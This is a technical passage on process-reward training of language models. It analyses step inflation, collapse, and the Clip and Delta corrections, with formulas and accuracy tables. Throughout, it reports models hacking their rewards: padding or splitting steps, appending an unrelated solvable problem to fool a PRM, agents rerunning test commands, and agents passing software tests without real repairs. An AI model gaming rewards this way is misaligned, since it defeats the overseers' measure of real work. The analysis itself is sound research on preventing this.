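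The drift penalty also does little to discourage filler steps. At a weight of 0.1, it cancels a score of 0.9 only when training has made the filler step about 8,100 times as likely as it was at the start. If the reference model would write a line once in a thousand times, making that line certain incurs a penalty of 0.69, which leaves a net reward of 0.21 from a score of 0.9. For steps that score 0.12, the penalty exceeds the score once the step is a little over three times as likely as it was at the start. The output with the emoji suggests that the model avoided even this penalty. A run of one-word steps may make the next one-word step likely under the reference model too, so that each one adds little to the penalty.

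Developers can also subtract a constant from each step's score. Subtracting 0.5 still leaves a filler step scored at 0.9 with a reward of 0.4, while subtracting more than 0.9 would make the reward for most correct steps negative. Gao and colleagues tested this on the baseball problem and found that a padded solution could still receive a much higher reward than the original. Their own remedies limit the total by capping the step scores or by rewarding the difference between one step's score and the next.

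### Later reports and larger models

Step inflation has since appeared in models a few times larger. *Save the Good Prefix* reports step splitting during training in Qwen3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Instead of summing step scores, training used a PRM to locate the first faulty step in each wrong solution and gave the tokens before it a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct solution.

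Under that rule, the model can earn more for a wrong solution to the pen problem by splitting it into steps. If it writes the whole calculation as one step, the faulty percentage makes that step wrong and no steps come before it, so the solution earns nothing. If it writes four steps, the two correct ones at the start earn the reward. During training, the average number of steps on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose substantially more than it did when the researchers withheld the reward from the last stretch before the error. They describe the harm as verbose, overly fine-grained reasoning. Since a wrong solution could never earn more than half as much as a correct one, the model had much less reason to abandon the problem than the model in the 2024 run.

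In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw a 7-billion-parameter model split simple operations into too many sub-steps, even though their reward averaged the step judgments instead of adding them. Cheng and colleagues used summed rewards in a run that collapsed, and they describe the result as thinking without solving.

Language models that act as agents can have a similar problem, because each search or command can serve as a step. *OpenReward* (2025) describes agents that gather evidence with tools before they judge an answer. Its reward for using tools applies only when the final judgment is correct. When the researchers removed that condition, so that the reward for tool use no longer depended on the result, the agents searched too much. When they rewarded only the final judgment, the agents searched too little. Of the agent reports, the excess searching in this one is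 the closest to step inflation.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) raises the same concern about software agents. Part of its reward depends on a language model's judgment of whether the agent went through a cycle of fixing and retrying, and an agent can satisfy that judge by running the same test command several times. The researchers added a second score that gives each action −1 if it fits a pattern such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. This removes the first premise for that score, because an extra action can never increase it. Sensible actions score 0, so the score does not push the agent to stop early either.

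Verma's book reports results for a search agent, though they come from one practitioner's own runs. The agent's reward added a score for correctness to a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for cost, redundant searches and invalid actions. By training step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was earning the bonus on wrong answers, which the sum allowed. This was not step inflation, since the agent made only about one search per question. The outputs later grew until they hit the length limit, and the collapse came back after Verma doubled the limit.

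Verma also warns that an agent rewarded for each field it completes on a web form will keep filling in fields, but gives no measurements for that case. The same book reports that an agent rewarded only for correct answers also made too many tool calls. So repeated actions, like long answers, don't prove that a per-step reward is at fault.

None of the cases of step inflation in mathematics involves a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, but with the corrected step scores, and they list larger models as future work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a leading open model, describes reward hacking during training. Its cases come from software repair, where the agent could pass the tests without working out the repair from the bug report, and they are not evidence about summed step scores.

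The break-even calculation does not depend on model size, so a larger model trained on raw summed scores would have the same incentive to inflate its steps. It would probably learn to do so with less training, and a higher output limit would let it add more steps. A larger PRM might score empty steps close to zero, which would weaken the incentive to pad but not the incentive to split steps.

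## Clipping scores and rewarding differences between steps

After the run that collapsed, Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, Clip and Delta. Both still add up the step scores, but change them first. Clip lowers the scores so that no step can earn more than zero. Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score, so that most terms cancel when the training algorithm adds them up. Developers can also apply Clip and then Delta.

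### Clip

Clip has one setting, a threshold $\eta$, and turns a step score $r_k$ into

$$c_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold gets zero, and a step below it gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. With a threshold of 0.5, the pen solution with the wrong percentage gets 0, 0, −0.1 and 0, for a total of −0.1. The filler steps in manipulation A and the fragments in manipulation B all score 0.95, so they add nothing and the total stays at −0.1. Merging the last three steps (C) or writing one irrelevant line (D) raises the total to 0, because no step is left below the threshold.

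Correcting the mistake also raises the total to 0. At this threshold, Clip gives the same total for solving the problem, hiding the mistake and abandoning the problem, so only the success reward separates them. Whether the totals are equal depends on the threshold.

| Version | Raw sum | Clip, threshold 0.5 | Clip, threshold 0.9 | Clip, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 3.10 | −0.10 | −0.55 | −0.90 |
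| Correct the mistake | 3.60 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| A. Append four filler steps | 6.90 | −0.10 | −0.55 | −1.10 |
| B. Split step 1 into three | 5.00 | −0.10 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| C. Merge steps 2 to 4 | 1.65 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| D. Write one irrelevant line | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the corrected solution scores higher than the merged one, though the irrelevant line still scores highest. At 1, each step's penalty is one minus its score. For scores close to 1, this is almost the same as the negative logarithm, so Clip closely approximates the log form of the product. Like the log form, it ranks the short solution with the mistake above a correct solution with 25 steps at 0.95. At either lower threshold, those 25 steps receive no penalty. A low threshold therefore protects long, correct solutions but fails to penalize moderately bad steps.

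Clipped scores are never positive, so adding a step can't raise their total. This removes one of the conditions for step inflation but leaves a weaker incentive to stop early. With a threshold of 0.5, a step scoring 0.30 lowers the total by 0.2. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, writing that step raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 4 percentage points. Ten such steps would together have to increase it by more than 40 points.

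Models learn to avoid a per-step penalty by writing fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues reduced each step's process reward by the average process reward of the other answers in its group. When two answers had the same aggregated score, the one with more steps lost more reward, and the model shifted to single-step answers.

### Delta and its proof

Delta gives step $k$ of a $K$-step solution the reward

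$$d_k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1,\\ r_k & \text{if } k=K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K.\end{cases}$$

Gao and colleagues give the last step no process reward, arguing that the success reward is enough to guide it. The pen solution with the mistake scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, so its rewards are 0.05, 0.50, 0.40 and 0. The second step earns the most because a bad step follows it. Training uses each step's return rather than its own reward, so this doesn't encourage the model to follow a good step with a bad one.

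For any step before the last, the process part of the return is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{K-2}(r_i-r_{i+1})+r_{K-1}=r_k .$$

Step $k$ subtracts $r_{k+1}$, step $k+1$ adds it back and subtracts $r_{k+2}$, and so on until step $K-1$, which adds back the last subtracted score and subtracts nothing. Only $r_k$ is left after this cancelling, which is called telescoping. For $k=1$, the total for the whole solution is therefore the first step's score, which can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes.

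Here that total is 0.95, and it stays the same if the model corrects the mistake, pads the solution, splits the first step or merges the rest, because the first step scores 0.95 in all of these versions. The irrelevant line gets 0 because it is both the first and the last step of its solution. The total therefore doesn't depend on whether the percentage is right, and the model can learn about later steps from Delta only through the returns of those steps.

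The cancellation is exact only if the training algorithm doesn't discount later rewards. A discount of 0.99 per step lowers a step's return by about 0.09 if ten more non-final steps follow it and each scores 0.9. The reduction grows with the number of remaining steps, so discounting makes Delta slightly penalize long solutions.

### What Delta rewards at the end of a step

Theorem 1 in the appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper gives the full returns. The return for each step before the last is that step's weighted score plus the success reward, and the return for the last step is the success reward alone. The rest of this subsection derives its analysis from that theorem and goes further than the paper does.

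Suppose a model has just written a step that scores 0.9 and can either end the solution or go on. If it ends, that step is the last one and its return is the success reward. If it goes on, the same step is no longer the last and its return is 0.9 higher. As long as the answer is equally likely to be right either way, going on wins by 0.9. (This counts the line break that opens a new step as part of the step before it. If a developer counts it with the new step, going on wins by the new step's score when yet another step follows, and by nothing otherwise.)

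Delta therefore still gives the model an incentive to write one more step, but that incentive doesn't grow with the number of steps likely to follow. Under raw summed scores, continuing also adds the scores of all later steps. In the earlier comparison of stopping with padding, a model with a 90% chance of adding another filler step at every opportunity gained 9.0 by continuing. Under Delta it gains 0.9, whatever it is likely to do afterwards. A success reward of 5 can outweigh that 0.9 if continuing makes a correct answer much less likely.

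After a model has written the right answer, though, adding another line such as "We have now found the cost" is unlikely to make the answer wrong, and only the drift penalty counts against the 0.9. The model then faces the same choice again, with the same 0.9 at stake. In principle, a model trained with Delta could still learn to keep writing after its answer, only more slowly. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the habit, since a padded correct answer is still correct.

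Gao and colleagues attribute the success of their corrections to the upper limit on a solution's total reward. That cannot be the whole explanation for Delta, because the training update does not follow the gradient of the bounded total. A gradient update normally credits a step only with rewards that arrive after it, which is valid because what the model writes now cannot change earlier rewards. Under Delta, a later step can change an earlier reward. In the pen solution, the reward for step 2 is 0.90 − 0.40, and the 0.40 is not known until the model has written step 3. In the return of step 2, the 0.40 that step 3 earns cancels the subtraction. The return of step 3 includes the 0.40 but not the subtraction.

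If the update did include that subtraction in step 3's process return, the return would be 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the return for every other step after the first would also be 0. This follows because the total equals the first step's score. An update that matched the bounded total would therefore teach the model only to write a high-scoring first step and at least one step after it.

Delta credits each step, apart from the last, with its own score and the final outcome, and ignores the scores of all other steps. A developer could get the same returns by summing the success reward forward as usual and not summing the step scores. A step therefore gets no credit for making later steps better, except through the final answer. If the model sets up a problem badly and its next five steps score poorly because of it, the low scores count only against those five steps.

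### Clipping before taking differences

Gao and colleagues also combined the corrections by clipping the scores and then taking differences. The later scores cancel as before, so a step's return is its clipped score plus the success reward. The table shows the process part of the return for each step of the pen solution with the mistake, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Step | Raw sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
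|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs | 3.10 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5 × 3 = $15 | 2.15 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20% of 15 is $5 | 1.25 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 15 − 5 = $10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip alone also penalizes the two correct steps before the wrong percentage. Delta alone gives the wrong step a positive return, which discourages it only if the model usually scores higher at that point. Combining them penalizes the wrong step and leaves the other steps alone, which is close to what developers hope to get from a PRM.

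Clipping also changes the choice at the end of a step. If the step scored above the threshold, its clipped score is zero, so ending and continuing give the same reward and the incentive to continue is gone. If it scored below the threshold, continuing brings a penalty equal to the shortfall, which ending avoids. At a threshold of 0.5, that penalty is at most 0.5, a tenth of the success reward, so it is seldom worth leaving a solvable problem unfinished.

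A model can avoid the penalty more easily by doing its doubtful work in the last step, which never receives a process reward. If the model writes "20% of 15 is $5, so the pens cost $10" as one final step, the −0.10 disappears. In the extreme case, the model writes a single step and earns only the success reward. This step reduction is harmless compared with the collapse under raw scores, because the model is then just training on checked answers.

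### The test on altered solutions

Gao and colleagues first tested the corrections on fixed text, without training a model. They used the two altered versions of the baseball-card solution, one with added nonsense lines and one with a repeated middle step, and made a third that repeated the closing sentence, "The answer is: 110". They then computed each version's return as the repetitions increased, under the raw scores, Clip, Delta and two older remedies for long answers.

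The two older remedies are length normalization, which divides each step's score by the number of steps $K$ so that the total is the mean score, and a length penalty, which subtracts an amount from each step's score. Under both, some repetitive solutions still received a higher return than the original correct one. Clip and Delta both kept the return from growing as repetitions were added, and under Clip it fell steadily.

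The failure of the length penalty depends on its size. Gao and colleagues describe it as a constant for each step, but the formula in their appendix is

$$r_k-k\,c,$$

where $c$ is the penalty, so the tenth step pays ten times as much as the first. Take $c=0.05$ and filler lines that score 0.9, appended to a three-step solution. Under the formula, each line adds something up to the 17th step, and the fourteen lines from the 4th to the 17th add 5.25 between them, more than the success reward for a right answer. If the penalty is instead a constant 0.05, the filler never stops paying.

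The steady fall under Clip means that the PRM scored at least some of the repeated lines below the threshold, since Clip doesn't penalize lines above it. The filler headings that the model wrote in the collapsed run all scored above 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.9, Clip would have neither rewarded nor penalized them.

Delta was almost certain to pass the test, because its total is the first step's score plus the success reward, and none of the three alterations changes the first step. The result confirms the algebra, but it can't show what a model would learn when trained step by step with Delta.

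### Training results on MATH

Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with each version, using the same setup as the run that collapsed. All versions include the success reward. The figures are accuracies on the MATH test set after five epochs, unless the table gives another epoch.

| Added to the success reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58% | 27.05% |
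| Standard normalization, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Standard normalization, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Standard normalization is DeepSeekMath's adjustment of the step scores. The table leaves out length normalization and the length penalty because Gao and colleagues tried them only on the altered solutions, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with either would have collapsed.

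The results strongly support the claim that the corrections stopped the collapse. Greedy accuracy fell below 13% with raw scores and with standard normalization, but finished above 30% with each of the three corrected versions. A gap of about 18 points on a test of 5,000 problems is far too large to be luck.

The evidence that the corrections beat the success reward is much weaker. Clip alone had slightly lower greedy accuracy than the success reward. Delta led by 0.10 points, or five of the 5,000 problems, and the combination led by 0.86 points, or 43 problems. A score near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of test problems alone, and Gao and colleagues report one figure per version, with no spread over repeated runs.

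Reorganizing the training batch, a change unrelated to step scores, altered the results by about as much as adding Clip or Delta did. In their batch-size study, they trained the same model on the success reward alone, always with 8,192 solutions per batch, and varied how many questions those solutions covered. Greedy accuracy was 30.12% with one solution for each of 8,192 questions and 30.66% with four solutions for each of 2,048. Sampled accuracy ranged from 25.82% to 27.05%.

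### Six models

The remaining experiments apply Clip followed by Delta to six models from Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each PRM started from the same base model as the model it was used to train. The table compares the success reward alone with the success reward plus corrected step scores, again on MATH.

| Model | Greedy, success reward alone | Greedy, with step scores | Change | Sampled, success reward alone | Sampled, with step scores | Change |
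|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | +0.86 | 27.05 | 28.20 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | +0.68 | 66.29 | 68.13 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | +0.44 | 74.22 | 74.63 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | +0.40 | 56.39 | 58.17 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | −0.42 | 73.12 | 74.09 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | +0.22 | 79.95 | 81.22 | +1.27 |

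Greedy accuracy rose for five of the six models, by less than a point each time, and the average change over all six was +0.36 points. For Qwen2-7B, step scores raised it by 0.40 points, while enlarging the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 questions had raised it by 1.08 points with the success reward alone.

The evidence from sampled accuracy is better. It rose for all six models, by 1.24 points on average, which would be unlikely if the step scores had no effect. Gao and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is right, which they treat as a rough upper limit on what a model can do. This rose by only 0.12 points on average, with no change for Qwen2-1.5B and a fall of 0.18 for Qwen2-7B. They name the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B as the only exception to consistent improvement, but these two results are also exceptions. The step scores seem to have made the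 models a little more reliable on problems they could already solve.

The effect was smaller on GSM8K. Gains in sampled accuracy over the success reward ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 0.83 points for Qwen2-Math-1.5B.

Comparing trained models with untrained ones makes the paper's main results look more impressive. For instance, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH rose by 28.46 points, from 52.76% to 81.22%, but the success reward alone accounts for 27.19 of those points. Much of that gain probably came from fixing a fault, since Gao and colleagues noticed that the untrained model tended to produce strange characters when sampled.

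### Evidence from other groups

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) independently supports the finding that standard normalization fails. It tested a form of GRPO adapted from DeepSeekMath, with scores from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and no outcome reward. The model almost stopped putting its final answers in the box that marks them, and accuracy fell to 4.3%, about 36 points below training on outcomes alone. With the outcome reward added, accuracy still ended at 4.0%. The method therefore failed even with a stronger PRM than the one Gao and colleagues trained.

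The same study found that the PRM can safely be used as a baseline for the outcome reward. A baseline that depends only on what the model has already written does not change which behavior gets more reward on average, so the model gains nothing by inflating it. Training with this baseline gave almost the same result as training on outcomes alone, with a difference of −0.2 percentage points.

Clip limits reward, and limiting reward also helps in training on human preferences. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different ceilings on the scores from a reward model that rates whole answers. Lower ceilings reduced the reward the language model collected and raised its win rate against other answers. Increasing the drift penalty tenfold had the same effects. Step inflation cannot occur when the reward is for the whole answer, so these results support Clip only by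 analogy.

The order of clipping and differencing matters. Gao and colleagues clip the scores and then take differences, so the differences still telescope. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips the differences themselves, and does not claim that the resulting reward leaves the goal of training unchanged. Suppose the limit is 0.3 in either direction. If a step lowers the measure of progress by 0.7, the agent loses only 0.3. If it then recovers in steps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, it earns the full 0.7, for a net reward of 0.4 even though it has only returned to where it started.

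They did not observe agents breaking and repairing their work in this way. Only 0.4% of steps lost credit in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 3.3% to 5% in WebShop, a simulated online store. In one comparison, on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version without clipping performed best.

Two other designs combine properties of Clip and Delta without using either formula. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives each step the logarithm of the probability that it keeps the solution on a correct path, given that the earlier steps did. Like Clip's, this reward is never positive. It comes from potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards as differences. Unlike Delta, it subtracts the value of the state before a step, so each step is rewarded for its own effect. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large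 Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a step only when it makes the known answer more likely than after any earlier step, so a detour that lowers the likelihood and then restores it earns nothing. The full method beat outcome-only GRPO on all eight data sets in single runs, by 2.2 points on GSM8K, but it also included training on the model's own correct solutions, so the gain isn't due to the step reward alone.

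None of this tests Clip or Delta directly, and the papers best placed to do so compared other methods. *Linking Process to Outcome* compares its reward with an outcome reward model and three other kinds of PRM. *Save the Good Prefix* uses two baselines that turn step judgments into one number for the whole answer. It also counts Gao and colleagues among those who maximize cumulative step scores, which describes Clip well but not Delta, whose returns contain a single score. *PRPO* (2026) uses the average step score and the method of Cheng and colleagues as baselines. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reran four other process rewards, which beat outcome-only GRPO in all eight comparisons on questions with images and in seven of eight on text. Process rewards can evidently improve on rewarding checked answers alone, but the only evidence for the gain Gao and colleagues reported for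 Clip and Delta is still their own runs.

The choice of algorithm may be one reason. *Save the Good Prefix*, *PRPO* and *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* all build on GRPO, while Gao and colleagues used PPO. Delta does not carry over to GRPO unchanged. Basic GRPO gives every token of an answer the answer's total reward, and under Delta that total contains only the first step's score, so the later scores would have no influence. DeepSeekMath's version computes a return for each step, but it first subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward. If each answer in a group has four steps and opens with a score of 0.95, the Delta rewards average about 0.24 per step. Each remaining step then lowers the return by about 0.24, before the division by the standard deviation, so Delta becomes a length penalty.

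*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem with GRPO a "cumulative trap", in which summing the rewards from each step onward leads the model either to write longer answers or to cut its exploration short.

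## Averages and division by the number of steps

Summed rewards grow with every step, so the natural fix for step inflation is to divide the sum by the number of steps. The mean cannot exceed the highest step score, and a solution in which every step scores 1 has a mean of 1 whether it has three steps or thirty. A model therefore gains nothing by splitting a fully correct solution into more steps. Gao and colleagues tested this fix only on altered solutions, where repetition could still raise the mean.

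The protection ends once a solution contains a mistake. In the pen example with a perfect PRM, the mean is the fraction of correct steps, which is 0.75 for the solution with the wrong percentage. Splitting each correct step in two raises the mean to 0.857, and splitting each into ten raises it to 0.968, although the answer is still wrong.

For a solution with $K$ steps, $w$ of them wrong, one more correct step raises the fraction by

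$$\frac{w}{K(K+1)}.$$

An extra correct step does not change the average when no step is wrong. With one mistake in four steps, it raises the average by 0.05, and with one mistake in 19 steps, by 0.0026. The incentive to add steps therefore shrinks as the solution gets longer.

### Four rewards from one PRM

Rahman and colleagues trained the same model under four rewards built from one PRM, and one of the four includes an average. Their generative PRM writes a comment on each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They built its training data without known answers by having a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and labelling each step by majority vote. On 788 steps the researchers also labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

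The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 113,000 worked solutions with each step in its own pair of tags. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions per problem. In the formulas below, $y$ is the PRM's verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), $F$ is 1 if the solution has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of the solution's $K$ steps that the PRM marks correct. The verdict replaces the success reward, so these rewards don't depend on the known answer.

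The simplest of the four uses the verdict alone, with the usual GRPO advantage ($\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards):

$$r=F\,y,\qquad A=\frac{r-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

Rahman and colleagues call this reward "process-aware", because the PRM writes its verdict after judging the steps. Their Step-Augmented reward adds the fraction of correct steps, with a weight of 40%:

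$$r=F\left(0.4\,\frac{m}{K}+0.6\,y\right).$$

Selective Advantage keeps the verdict-alone advantage $A$, but applies it to step $j$ only where the PRM's mark for that step agrees with it:

$$A_j=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } A\ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is marked correct},\\ A & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is marked incorrect},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Global Step-Reward comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solution-writing model and its verifier together. Each step gets a reward of $c_k/K$, where $c_k$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. Training then adjusts and sums these rewards as DeepSeekMath does, with $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ the mean and standard deviation of all step rewards in the group. In the version that Rahman and colleagues used, this sum has a weight of 20%:

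$$A_k=0.8\,A+0.2\sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{c_j/K-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}.$$

The format condition $F$, which requires one answer tag, one boxed result and no text after the answer, was essential. Without it, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk whose answer is 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by a number, and the PRM gave the whole text a reward of 1. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fell to nearly zero.

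The table gives the average accuracy of each reward on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, along with the reported change in step count.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Number of steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 41.13% | No count reported |
| Step-Augmented | Lowest of the four | Rose steadily |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% | Rose when training had no step penalty |
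| Global Step-Reward | 41.19% | Fell to one when training had no step penalty |

On the same measure, a model trained on the success reward reached 38%, and one trained on random rewards stayed at its starting level of 29.67%. The verdict-alone reward also scored higher than the success reward on a wider set of six benchmarks, averaging 47.4% against 43.9%.

A PRM trained to mark the steps without writing comments was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench, a test in which a PRM must locate the first wrong step. It scored 67.5, against 65.7 for the PRM that writes comments. As with the aggregation rules, this lead on a fixed test did not carry over to training. Used as a training reward, the PRM without comments did much worse, reaching 34.0% on the three-benchmark average.

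### Step inflation under a 40% average

Rahman and colleagues show how solutions changed under the Step-Augmented reward by printing two solutions to one problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The earlier solution converts the two numerals to base ten in two steps, and the later one takes nine. Some of the added lines only state what the solution will do next, such as express one quantity in terms of another.

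Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. If the PRM marks all their steps correct, both earn the full reward of 1, so the extra steps don't raise the reward on this problem. The model probably learned to add steps from problems where it makes mistakes, then did so everywhere. The longer solution mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two lines later. If the PRM marks that line wrong but still marks the answer correct, the reward is 0.4 × 38/39 + 0.6, about 0.990. A 19-step solution with the same mistake would earn about 0.979.

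These small differences can still change how a model writes, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a small gap a large effect when there are no larger ones. In the pen example, splitting the correct steps of the failed solution raises its reward only from 0.300 to 0.343, while a passing verdict is worth 0.6. But suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem fail, 15 of them earn 0.300, and the one that split its steps earns 0.343. That solution's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about +3.9, and it would be the same for a gap of any size. A single correct solution among 15 identical failures also gets this advantage. On problems the model can't solve, training can therefore reinforce splitting as strongly as it reinforces correct solutions on other problems.

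This calculation follows from the published formula, but Rahman and colleagues do not report step counts by difficulty, which would test it. They attribute the low accuracy of the Step-Augmented reward to step inflation, and the steadily rising training reward is consistent with that explanation. But the 40% share also gives wrong solutions partial credit, which could weaken training even if the number of steps stayed constant, and none of their runs separates the two effects.

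### Inflation under Selective Advantage

Selective Advantage does not use an average, and it works as a developer would want on a single solution. Suppose half the solutions in a group pass, so passing ones have an advantage of +1 and failing ones −1. The pen solution with the wrong percentage fails. The tokens in its percentage step get −1 and those in the three correct steps get 0, whereas training on the verdict alone would penalize all four steps.

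Without a step penalty, the number of steps grew even more than under the Step-Augmented reward. According to Rahman and colleagues, the PRM struggled to judge long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so most steps kept their advantages, which cancelled the selection. Under their formula, this explanation holds only for solutions that pass. In a failing solution, a step marked correct loses its advantage, so a PRM that misses the errors leaves the failure almost unpenalized.

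The formula suggests another reason for the growth. A safe line that the PRM always marks correct gets +1 in passing solutions and 0 in failing ones, an average of +0.5, even if the line has no effect on whether the solution passes. With the verdict alone, the same line would average 0. A difficult calculation may be marked wrong, and then it can get −1 but never +1. The update compares what the model wrote with what it might have written in the same place, so it favors easy lines over hard ones. Splitting a hard calculation into small pieces, most of them safe, is rewarded for the same reason.

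Selective Advantage nevertheless has the best accuracy in the comparison, 44.0% against 41.13% for the verdict alone, but it is unclear whether that run used a step penalty. The growth occurred without a penalty, which implies that other runs had one. None of the four formulas includes it, though, and Rahman and colleagues do not give its formula or size elsewhere or identify the runs that used it. If the 44.0% run had a penalty, the best result depends on a correction that others cannot reproduce. If it had none, the most accurate model's solutions kept getting longer, and step inflation did less harm than in the run by Gao and colleagues.

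Selective Advantage's lead is uncertain. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, a single AIME problem moves the three-benchmark average by 1.1 points, and three problems would more than cover the gap. The main results also list accuracies of 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% for the verdict-alone reward on the same three benchmarks. These average 45.1%, which is higher than both the other average for that reward, 41.13%, and the 44.0% for Selective Advantage. The two averages for the verdict-alone reward therefore differ by about 4 points, more than the gap between the two rewards, and the researchers do not explain why.

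### Dividing each step's reward in RL Tango

*RL Tango* applies the division to each step instead of the whole solution. A correct step in a $K$-step solution earns $1/K$ and an incorrect one loses $1/K$. The stated purpose is to remove the model's bias toward step length, so it can choose a suitable number of steps for each problem.

The step rewards of a solution add up to the number of correct steps minus the number of wrong ones, divided by $K$. This is the fraction of correct steps, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, so before any centering the total has the same weakness as the mean. For example, the mathematics solution printed in *RL Tango* reaches a wrong answer in 17 steps. The verifier marks ten steps correct and seven incorrect, so the total is 3/17, about 0.18. Three of the correct steps each convert one logarithm to a number (a logarithm of 2 means the number is 100, for example).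 If the model had written those three conversions as one step, there would be eight correct steps and seven incorrect ones, and the total would be 1/15, about 0.07. Giving each conversion its own step more than doubled the reward.

A test of the method again used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward that combined the step rewards with a success reward. A verifier that started from Qwen2.5-7B was trained alongside the model and updated once for every three of the model's updates. It was trained only on whether its final verdict agreed with the checked answer and whether its output had the right format. After 200 updates, GRPO with these step rewards averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the success reward alone. Two other training algorithms gained about as much from the step rewards.

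### Why solutions shrank to one step

When Rahman and colleagues used this division in their Global Step-Reward without a step penalty, the model began to put its entire solution into one pair of step tags. This step reduction is the opposite of what happened under their other two step-based rewards. They attribute it to dilution, since a one-step solution earns the perfect step reward of 1/1, while a longer one earns a smaller reward for each step.

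Four correct steps earn 1/4 each, which adds up to 1, the same as one correct step earns. The return is the sum of the rewards, so a fully correct solution starts with the same return however many steps the model divides it into. Dilution alone therefore cannot be the cause.

The difference appears when training subtracts the group's mean from each step reward before adding the rewards up. The following calculation is derived from the published formulas and appears in neither paper. In a group of two fully correct solutions, one with two steps and one with four, the six step rewards have a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.118.

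| | Two-step solution | Four-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total before centering | 1 | 1 |
| Reward per step minus the mean | +1/6 | −1/12 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Advantage of the first token | +2.83 | −2.83 |

The first token's advantage includes every step, so it is two times 1.41 for the short solution and four times −0.71 for the long one. Both solutions are entirely correct, but the update makes the short one much more likely and the long one much less likely, purely because of their step counts.

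The same holds for any group of fully correct solutions. Each has a total of 1, so the mean of the pooled step rewards is $1/\bar K$, where $\bar K$ is the average number of steps per solution. The step-based advantage of the first token is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_S}\left(1-\frac{K}{\bar K}\right).$$

The first-token advantage is positive for solutions with fewer steps than average and negative for those with more. As the model shifts toward shorter solutions, the average falls, so a solution needs even fewer steps to get a positive advantage. Adding a one-step solution to the two in the table gives first-token advantages of +2.22 for one step, +0.55 for two and −2.77 for four. The pressure toward fewer steps stops only when every solution has one step, because all the step rewards are then equal.

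The bias appears only when the rewards are both divided by the number of steps and centered by subtracting the mean. Without the centering, both solutions have a total of 1. If the rewards are centered but not divided, every correct step earns the same +1, so subtracting the mean leaves zero everywhere. A similar bias caused the single-step answers that Cheng and colleagues saw.

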